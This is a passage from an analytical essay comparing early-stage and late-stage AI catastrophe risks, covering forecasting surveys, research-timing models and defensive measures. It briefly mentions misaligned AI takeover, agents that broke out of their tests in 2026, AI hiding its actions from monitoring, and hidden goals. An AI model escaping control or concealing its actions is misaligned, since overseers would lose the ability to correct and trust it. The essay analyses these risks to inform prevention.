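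Counting deaths leaves out other early-stage pathways. The median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that, if AI progress was rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. That might be the start of a permanent dictatorship, which the table would not include if it killed comparatively few people.

Another Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if language models reached certain abilities. The experts thought it would rise substantially. Asking about abilities instead of dates is a better way to study stages, but this study covered only one pathway, and an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be much smaller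 than COVID-19.

None of these surveys divides the risk by stage. The closest estimate comes from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. A comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* quotes a question that 13 of them answered about the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, "barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe". Their answer was 25 per cent. APS-AI means, roughly, AI with advanced abilities that can make plans and understands its own situation, so the question assumes that weaker AI has not already caused a catastrophe. This makes the answer close to the figure needed for the later stages in the formula. If weaker AI had, say, a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the takeover would add 24 percentage points to the total rather than 25.

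### Does the danger peak before a takeover?

Turchin and Denkenberger claim that danger peaks between the first self-improvement and global control. This could mean the risk per year or the total risk of each stage, and the two can differ greatly. In the invented example, the total risk is twice as high in the mature stage as in the young stage. But if the narrow stage lasts 20 years, the young stage one year and the mature stage a century, the risk per year is about 5 per cent in the young stage and 0.1 per cent in each of the others. The risk per year then peaks sharply in the young stage, although most of the total risk comes in the mature stage.

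The spread of risk also depends on whether a catastrophe is dated by the last chance to prevent it or by when people die. If an AI seized power in 2045 and covered the Earth with factories in 2060, people would lose their last chance to stop it in 2045 but die in 2060. The paperclip-making AI, which Turchin and Denkenberger place in the mature stage, is dangerous because it doesn't halt, so their point that halting is unlikely is no reason to expect safety after a takeover. Their claim about how the risk is spread is much more convincing if it refers to the last chance to prevent a catastrophe.

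Experts and superforecasters seem to disagree about whether the danger would pass. After the 2022 tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The 78 superforecasters who replied gave a median 1 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 and 3 per cent by 2200. The 23 experts gave 6 and 7 per cent. The experts expected nearly all of the danger to come within decades of AGI, as the claim would suggest, while the superforecasters thought extinction twice as likely in the following century as before 2100. However, the question covered extinction from any cause, and AGI could exist for a long time without taking over.

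The 2026 panel gives the claim a little support. In the rapid case, the experts' figures rise by 0.2 points a year between 2030 and 2050, and by 0.1 points a year after that. But 1, 5 and 10 per cent are the kind of round numbers people choose when they are unsure, and a different choice for 2050 could remove the decline in the yearly increase. Grey and Segerie's chart, in which risk rises with AI's capabilities, is also weak evidence, because they drew its curves only as an illustration.

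The 2018 claim remains a reasonable guess. It is most plausible if takeoff is fast, because the largest changes in AI would then happen during a short young stage, when people would have the least time to respond. If takeoff is slow, people might spend years with roughly human-level AI, and the risk could be spread much more evenly across the stages.

### How much can such estimates tell us?

Some of the figures come from very few people. Hadshar reports that the five AI experts (a fifth of the total) who best predicted other participants' answers gave a median 3 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12 per cent for the experts as a whole.

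The participants may also be unusual. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, and concern about AI is common in that movement. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to do so for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that some of the differences reflect how dangerous people think the world is in general.

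Another reader noted that the public's estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when the question used odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. An institute staff member replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less easily swayed by the format, but nobody had tested this.

Individual answers also varied enormously. According to *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, 5% of the tournament's forecasters who gave a risk above zero put the yearly chance of extinction from AI below about one in 80 million. Over the rest of the century, that comes to about one in a million, roughly 30,000 times lower than the experts' median. An average of such answers is therefore a poor guide to what any one forecaster believes.

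*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an article in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, argues that better samples would not solve the problem. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned down, but human extinction from AI is so unlike anything in the past that earlier events give no basis for estimating its probability. The objection is strongest for late-stage catastrophes. Parts of the early-stage estimates can rest on experience with epidemics, cyberattacks and false nuclear alarms, even if the combination that would kill a tenth of humanity has never occurred.

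Assigning a catastrophe to one cause is also hard. One forecaster in a later exercise by Samotsvety (2024) was unsure whether to count a war caused by AI under AI or under another category. Some members of FRI's 2026 panel thought AI was becoming so entangled with other dangers that they could hardly imagine a major catastrophe without it, while others expected nuclear war and pandemics to remain large risks of their own.

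The stages are not independent. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that less powerful systems, including those of its time, belong in discussions of existential risk. If early harms weaken governments, as in Bales's polycrisis, they raise the risk in later stages, and the formula does not show that the extra risk came from an earlier stage.

A shared cause can also make every stage more dangerous. Suppose we do not know whether we live in a careful world, where the three stages carry risks of 1, 2 and 4 per cent, or a careless one, where they carry 3, 8 and 16 per cent. If both are equally likely, the average risks are the same 2, 5 and 10 per cent as before, and the total is still about 16 per cent. That total averages 7 per cent in the careful world and 25 per cent in the careless one. Making a careless world careful would therefore cut the total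 risk by 18 percentage points, about twice the reduction from eliminating the riskiest stage's risk in the original example.

People could not easily tell which world they were in by waiting. If they survived both narrow AI and young AI, the probability that their world was the careful one would rise only from 50 to 52 per cent, because the careless world usually survives those stages too.

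## Should effort go to early-stage or late-stage threats?

An extra researcher does the most good where the danger is large, people can do something about it, and few others are trying. Even if a takeover by a superintelligence were the worst danger, the next researcher might do more good working on man-made viruses if thousands of people were already studying takeover and hardly anyone was studying the viruses. People can therefore favour work on one stage without dismissing the other.

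### Does coming sooner make a threat more urgent?

Narrow AI can help a terrorist before anyone has built a superintelligence, so early-stage threats need to be addressed sooner. They are also easier to define. Transformer points out that nobody agrees on what would count as AGI, which lets people dismiss the dangers by saying that researchers can't define what they fear. A laboratory can test whether a model helps people make a virus without settling what AGI means.

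An earlier deadline doesn't make a danger larger, though. In the previous section's invented example, removing all the risk from mature AI did more than five times as much good as removing all the risk from narrow AI. But people can deal with the early threats first and still work on the late ones afterwards, whereas they can't prevent an epidemic that has already happened.

This reply works only if there is enough time between the stages. If takeoff lasted a few months, or if alignment research needed twenty years, people who put off working on late-stage threats would start too late.

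### Preparing for danger that arrives early

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that early dangers deserve more effort than their probability alone would suggest, because fewer people can work on them. Only people already at work can help with a danger that arrives in three years, while people now at school could also help with one that arrives in 2060. He compared the case where roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years with the case where it arrives in the 50 years after that. "Early" here refers to when the danger arrives, not how capable the AI is, so his argument applies to self-improving AI as well as to narrow AI.

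Cotton-Barratt assumed that nobody knows how hard AI safety is, so that each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of success. Going from 10 researchers to 20 would help about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one extra person would help about 100 times as much in the smaller group. If AI arrives late, many more people will have worked on its safety, so each of them will have made less difference.

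His first model multiplies three ratios:

value of work for early arrival ÷ value of work for late arrival = *p* × *n* × *r*

Here *p* compares the chances of the two cases, *n* compares how useful today's work would be in each, and *r* is the total work that the late case will receive divided by the total for the early case. He collected guesses from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, with eight guesses for *p* and five for each of the others:

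| Ratio | Median guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *p*: chance of early arrival ÷ chance of late arrival | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| *n*: usefulness of today's work, early ÷ late | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| *r*: total work, late ÷ early | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| *h*: work done so far, late ÷ early | 3 | 1 to 10 |

With the median guesses, preparing for early arrival is worth about 3.3 times as much as preparing for late arrival (0.22 × 1.5 × 10), even though early arrival is much less likely.

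The model assumes that work done today doesn't attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes instead that today's researchers recruit others, who recruit others in turn. The late case allows more time for this recruitment, and the ratio becomes *p* × *h*, or 0.66, so preparing for late arrival is worth about 1.5 times as much as preparing for early arrival. He thought the truth lay between the two models.

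The results depend more on the guesses than on the choice of model. In the first model, taking the lowest guess for each ratio makes early work worth about an eighth as much as late work, while taking the highest makes it worth about 150 times as much. *p* has also changed since 2015, because many forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner. If it rose to 1 and nothing else changed, preparing for early arrival would be worth more in both models, by 15 to 1 and 3 to 1. But far more people now work on early arrival than in 2015, so that assumption does not hold. The models are most useful for showing that a low probability alone does not justify ignoring an early danger.

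Turchin makes a similar point with the example of a bridge. An engineer needs to know the earliest date on which it might collapse, because a repair planned for the average date would come too late about half the time. But "earliest" has no natural limit, since there is some tiny chance of disaster tomorrow. Turchin sets the cut-off at 5 per cent in one part of his article and 10 per cent in another. He also warns that a hasty attempt to ban AI would probably fail, and might damage slower projects that had a better chance.

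Cotton-Barratt notes that if advanced AI has a 1 per cent chance of arriving soon, someone who spends twenty years preparing for it will probably look foolish afterwards, even if the decision was right. People may therefore avoid such work for reasons unrelated to its value.

### When is research worth most?

Timing is also an argument for late-stage work, because some research can't be hurried. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), compares it to building a skyscraper, where each floor can be built only after the one below. If alignment depends on a long series of discoveries, hiring a thousand researchers in the final year won't make up for a late start.

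However, Ord was less sure of this than of his other points, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. He also described a strong reason to wait. People see distant problems poorly, so they may study the wrong danger, or solve by hand something that later tools would make easy. He thought specific research done in 2014 was plausibly worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. But recruiting people, raising money and finding out which problems mattered could be worth ten times as much if done early, because the benefits would grow.

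Ord therefore recommended mostly this kind of groundwork "over the next decade", with more direct research to follow. That decade ended in 2024. Researchers can also now study models that resemble the ones they worry about, so their work is less likely to be misdirected than it was in 2014.

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord put his median date for AI powerful enough to take over the world at 2038, with an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years. He urged governments and academics to do more to prepare for an early date. But he suspected that people who already work on AI risk were focusing too much on an early date and neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a field of research. Forethought's newsletter edition of the essay includes his estimate that AI this powerful has about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years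 to have an effect would keep about 80 per cent of its expected value.

The best choice may also depend on how much someone could reduce the risk in each scenario. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automatic by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50 per cent more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 one, partly because a slower transition would make it harder for a few people to seize power. Reducing the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

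Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well manage this, but that donors probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. Forethought calls its work a rough research note, and its percentages depend on debatable judgements about which countries will lead and how well they would use their power. The difference between researchers and donors doesn't depend on those percentages, and it is a good reason for the two groups to choose differently.

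### Would solving alignment deal with the early threats too?

Turchin and Denkenberger think alignment research would not protect people at every stage, which is a reason to work on early threats separately. Narrow AI depends mostly on people, they argue, so methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not apply to it. For example, a program that designs proteins for a terrorist is already doing what its user intends.

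One objection is that a model can be aligned with society's interests as well as its user's. Companies already train language models to refuse requests for help with weapons, using some of the same methods they use to make models honest. Alignment research has therefore reduced at least one kind of misuse.

But a system can refuse a harmful request only if it understands what the user wants. A protein-design program can't tell a vaccine researcher from someone designing a poison, because both give it the same kind of problem. Someone who downloads a language model can also train it to stop refusing. Alignment is therefore a useful defence for models that a company runs on its own computers, including the agents that broke out of their tests in 2026, but a poor one for specialised tools and downloaded models.

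Early events might also determine how well people handle the later stages. An early disaster might serve as a warning or, as Forethought suggests, leave the survivors less democratic and less willing to cooperate. The effects of early institutions are easier to predict. If inspectors already have the right to examine AI companies when the first self-improving system appears, nobody has to negotiate that right during an emergency. But a government that has already used narrow AI to suppress its critics could face little opposition when it decides how to use a more powerful system.

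### How much more is at stake in the late stages?

The usual argument for late-stage work is that extinction would prevent everything humanity might achieve over the next thousands or millions of years. On this view, even slightly reducing the chance of a takeover could be worth more than preventing a war.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) objects that such calculations often ignore background risk, the chance that something else will destroy humanity later. If humanity has a 20 per cent chance of extinction every century, it can expect to survive four more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk entirely would raise the average to five. If the risk were 10 per cent a century, the average would rise from nine to ten. In both cases the gain is one century, which is valuable but far less than millions of years. *High risk, low reward*,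 another paper by Thorstad, concludes that the more dangerous someone thinks the future is, the less they should expect to gain from reducing existential risk.

A supporter of late-stage work can reply that the risk might not stay constant. If humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence and then becomes much safer, getting through that period could secure a very long future. The argument from stakes therefore depends on the danger being temporary. It also applies to some early-stage threats, since a permanent dictatorship that relied on narrow AI would deprive humanity of much of the same future.

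The other main argument for focusing on late-stage threats is that a takeover would be irreversible, for the reasons behind the world-taker view. Late-stage threats therefore need work in advance, while people can learn to deal with some early ones by trial and error. This is a good reason to start alignment research before anyone can test it fully. It is a weaker reason to neglect early threats, because some of them, such as engineered pandemics, are also too dangerous to learn about by trial and error.

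### Don't governments and companies already handle ordinary security?

Banks pay people to stop hackers, power companies plan for blackouts and health ministries watch for epidemics, but none of them has a team working on how to restrain a superintelligence. The alignment field is also tiny compared with the cybersecurity industry, which employs millions, so one more person adds proportionally more to alignment.

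But these organisations mainly protect themselves against losses they would bear. Suppose a spare transformer costs a power company £5 million and reduces the chance of a very long blackout by 1 percentage point. The blackout would cost the company £100 million and society £10 billion. The transformer is therefore worth £100 million to society but only £1 million to the company, so the company won't buy it.

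Most security spending also goes toward common events. A bank that is good at stopping fraud may never have considered what it would do if every other bank, the telephone network and the electricity supply failed in the same week. The existing industry is therefore a good reason not to spend charitable money on ordinary cybersecurity, but preparation for a global catastrophe is much more neglected.

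### What would it cost to delay powerful AI?

Some people who fear a takeover want to delay superintelligence until researchers know how to control it. The drawback, which Turchin and Denkenberger include in their table, is that an engineered pandemic or another disaster might come before any AI can prevent it. They mention Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny", a limited superintelligence that would watch over the world, as one possible system of this kind.

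How much risk a delay adds depends on how dangerous the world is in the meantime. Suppose superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction but would end all other risks if it went well. If the other risks come to 0.1 per cent a year, a 20-year delay adds about 2 percentage points of risk, and it is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from superintelligence to 7 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, the same delay adds about 18 points, so it would be a mistake even if it made superintelligence perfectly safe.

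The argument assumes that people could build a superintelligence that protected them, but those who want a delay doubt this. Less powerful AI might also provide much of the protection, for example by speeding up vaccine design.

The yearly risk can also be lowered by checking DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment, which would make a delay less dangerous. Someone worried only about a takeover by a superintelligence would therefore still have a reason to support early-stage work, because it would give alignment researchers more time.

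### Are the early threats still neglected?

In 2018, Turchin and Denkenberger complained that both main camps neglected narrow AI viruses and young AI. Baum (2020), in *Medium-term artificial intelligence and society*, agreed that people had largely overlooked the period between present AI and its distant future. His support is not fully independent, because Denkenberger belonged to Baum's research institute, and he and Turchin thanked Baum for his ideas in their 2018 paper.

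The complaint is much less accurate now. Leading developers have published frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards once a model has certain dangerous abilities. OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Roughly, a model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones that could be far more destructive. Anthropic also has a threshold for faster AI research, described in an earlier section.

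These are largely the dangers that Turchin and Denkenberger thought people had missed. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents.

A threshold shows that a company is paying attention, but not that it is doing enough. Each company writes its own thresholds, judges whether its models have reached them, and can change them. Crossing one leads mainly to precautions around that company's model, not to broader protections such as vaccines or spare transformers for the power grid.

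Several early-stage pathways still have no clear owner:

- **Specialised biological tools.** University researchers often publish these for anyone to use. The AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply to general-purpose models, and the Act exempts AI that people develop and use only for scientific research. Few university groups have anything like a large company's safety team.
- **Downloaded models.** A developer can test a model before releasing it, but can't watch what people do with their own copies or take those copies back.
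- **Military AI.** The AI Act excludes it. Each army is responsible for its own warning systems, but no organisation is responsible for how two rival systems would react to each other in a crisis.
- **Recovery from a worldwide failure.** A power company may plan to borrow engineers and parts from its neighbours, which won't work if the neighbours need them too.
- **Harms that build up together.** One ministry tracks unemployment, another handles cyberattacks and a regulator watches the media. It is nobody's job to notice that all three are making a country easier to overthrow.

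Responsibility for young AI is the easiest to assign, because only a few companies could build it soon and they already measure how much research their models do. But those companies are competing to build it, so an outside body with the power to order one of them to stop would be more reliable.

### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

A related dispute is over which risks should get attention. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial was referring to harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. Some critics add that technology companies benefit from talk of extinction because it draws attention away from what their products already do.

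*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read about AI's present harms, and a third read about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. To keep the style the same, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines as if for the *New York Times*.

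The headlines about existential risk made people more likely to think that AI could cause such a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still considered more likely.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, well within the range of chance. Since Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, one or two odd results are unsurprising.

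This is good evidence that such headlines don't make the public stop caring about present harms, at least straight away. It doesn't show whether the headlines affect spending or laws. People can be very concerned about two dangers at once, but a government can't spend the same money on both. The experiments also compared existential risk with harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They didn't test whether fear of an AI takeover distracts people from engineered pandemics or false nuclear alarms, which is closer to what worried Turchin and Denkenberger.

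*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) discusses how attention to one field affects the other outside experiments. Researchers in AI ethics mostly study present harms, while those in AI safety mostly study extinction and loss of control. Häggström, who says his sympathies lie more with AI safety, found that demands for the other side to be quieter came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He explains that attention to one field can take resources from a neighbouring field or attract more people to both. He cites a preliminary study by Grunewald, which found that AI ethics gained attention and resources during 2023, after two famous open letters about the dangers of advanced AI. But the release of GPT-4 that spring could have caused much of the increase.

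Warnings about extinction might also be less useful than their supporters hope. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They also argue that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern. If they are right, campaigners who want rules for superintelligence might have more success supporting rules that also address nearer harms.

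### Attempts to reconcile the two sides

Several writers think this division is a mistake. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, proposed instead distinguishing people who develop AI out of intellectual interest from people who care about its effects on society. Baum named three things that everyone in the second group could support: persuading more AI researchers to care about social effects, technical research that makes both present and future systems safer, and policies that cover both.

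*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, likewise argues that the two sets of problems are connected in many ways, so researchers who study one have good reasons to take the other seriously. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, suggest that a clearer account of what people disagree about would reveal neglected subjects. Someone may call a problem "long-term" because it involves very capable AI, because its effects would last a long time, because it is uncertain or because it is extreme. An engineered pandemic in 2027 would be extreme, but the AI that contributed to it might be ordinary, so it doesn't clearly fit in either camp.

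Häggström adds that "long-term" has become confusing now that some experts expect the critical developments within a few years. All this makes cooperation easier, but people who agree that both kinds of danger are serious still have to decide what to fund first.

### Which measures help at more than one stage?

Some precautions are useful against only one kind of danger, while others would help whether the attacker was a terrorist, an escaped AI or something more powerful:

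| Measure | Narrow AI | Young AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering a chatbot's answers about pathogens | Slows a terrorist who relies on that chatbot | Little help | Little help |
| Screening DNA orders | Can stop a terrorist's order | Can stop an escaped AI's order | Little help if it can build its own laboratory |
| Guarding a model's files | Stops thieves | Makes escape harder | Helps only before it escapes |
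| Manual controls and spare parts for power grids | Shorten a blackout | Weaken an AI's threats | Little help |
| Recording and checking what AI agents do | Reveals some misuse | Reveals unauthorised actions | May fail if it can hide its actions |
| Methods for finding a model's hidden goals | Little help with design tools | Could reveal a plan to escape | Could reveal a plan before release |
| Ways for powerful AIs to make agreements they can't break | Little help | Some help if rivals are close | Could prevent a war between AIs |

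Guarding a model's files is perhaps the best example of a measure that helps against both early-stage and late-stage threats, and responsibility for it clearly falls to the company that holds the files. Separate nuclear warning systems are another example, because they protect against both computer errors and an AI trying to start a war.

Few of the shared measures would do much against a superintelligence that had already escaped. They reduce late-stage danger mainly by keeping society stable and by stopping weaker systems before they become stronger. They would therefore be much less useful if superintelligence arrived suddenly than if it developed gradually.

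Some measures reduce one danger and increase another. Worldwide surveillance might catch people making pathogens, but Turchin and Denkenberger warn that it could become an oppressive global dictatorship. A misaligned AI that took control of the system could also use it to find anyone who resisted. Releasing a model for anyone to download helps outside researchers look for faults, but also gives it to people who want to misuse it.

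The shared measures are worth funding first where they are cheap and nobody else is paying for them. Beyond that, people's skills should affect the choice. A virologist can probably do more good by improving defences against pandemics than by learning to study neural networks, even if a takeover is the greater danger. An expert in training large models has better reasons to work on alignment, because few other people can.
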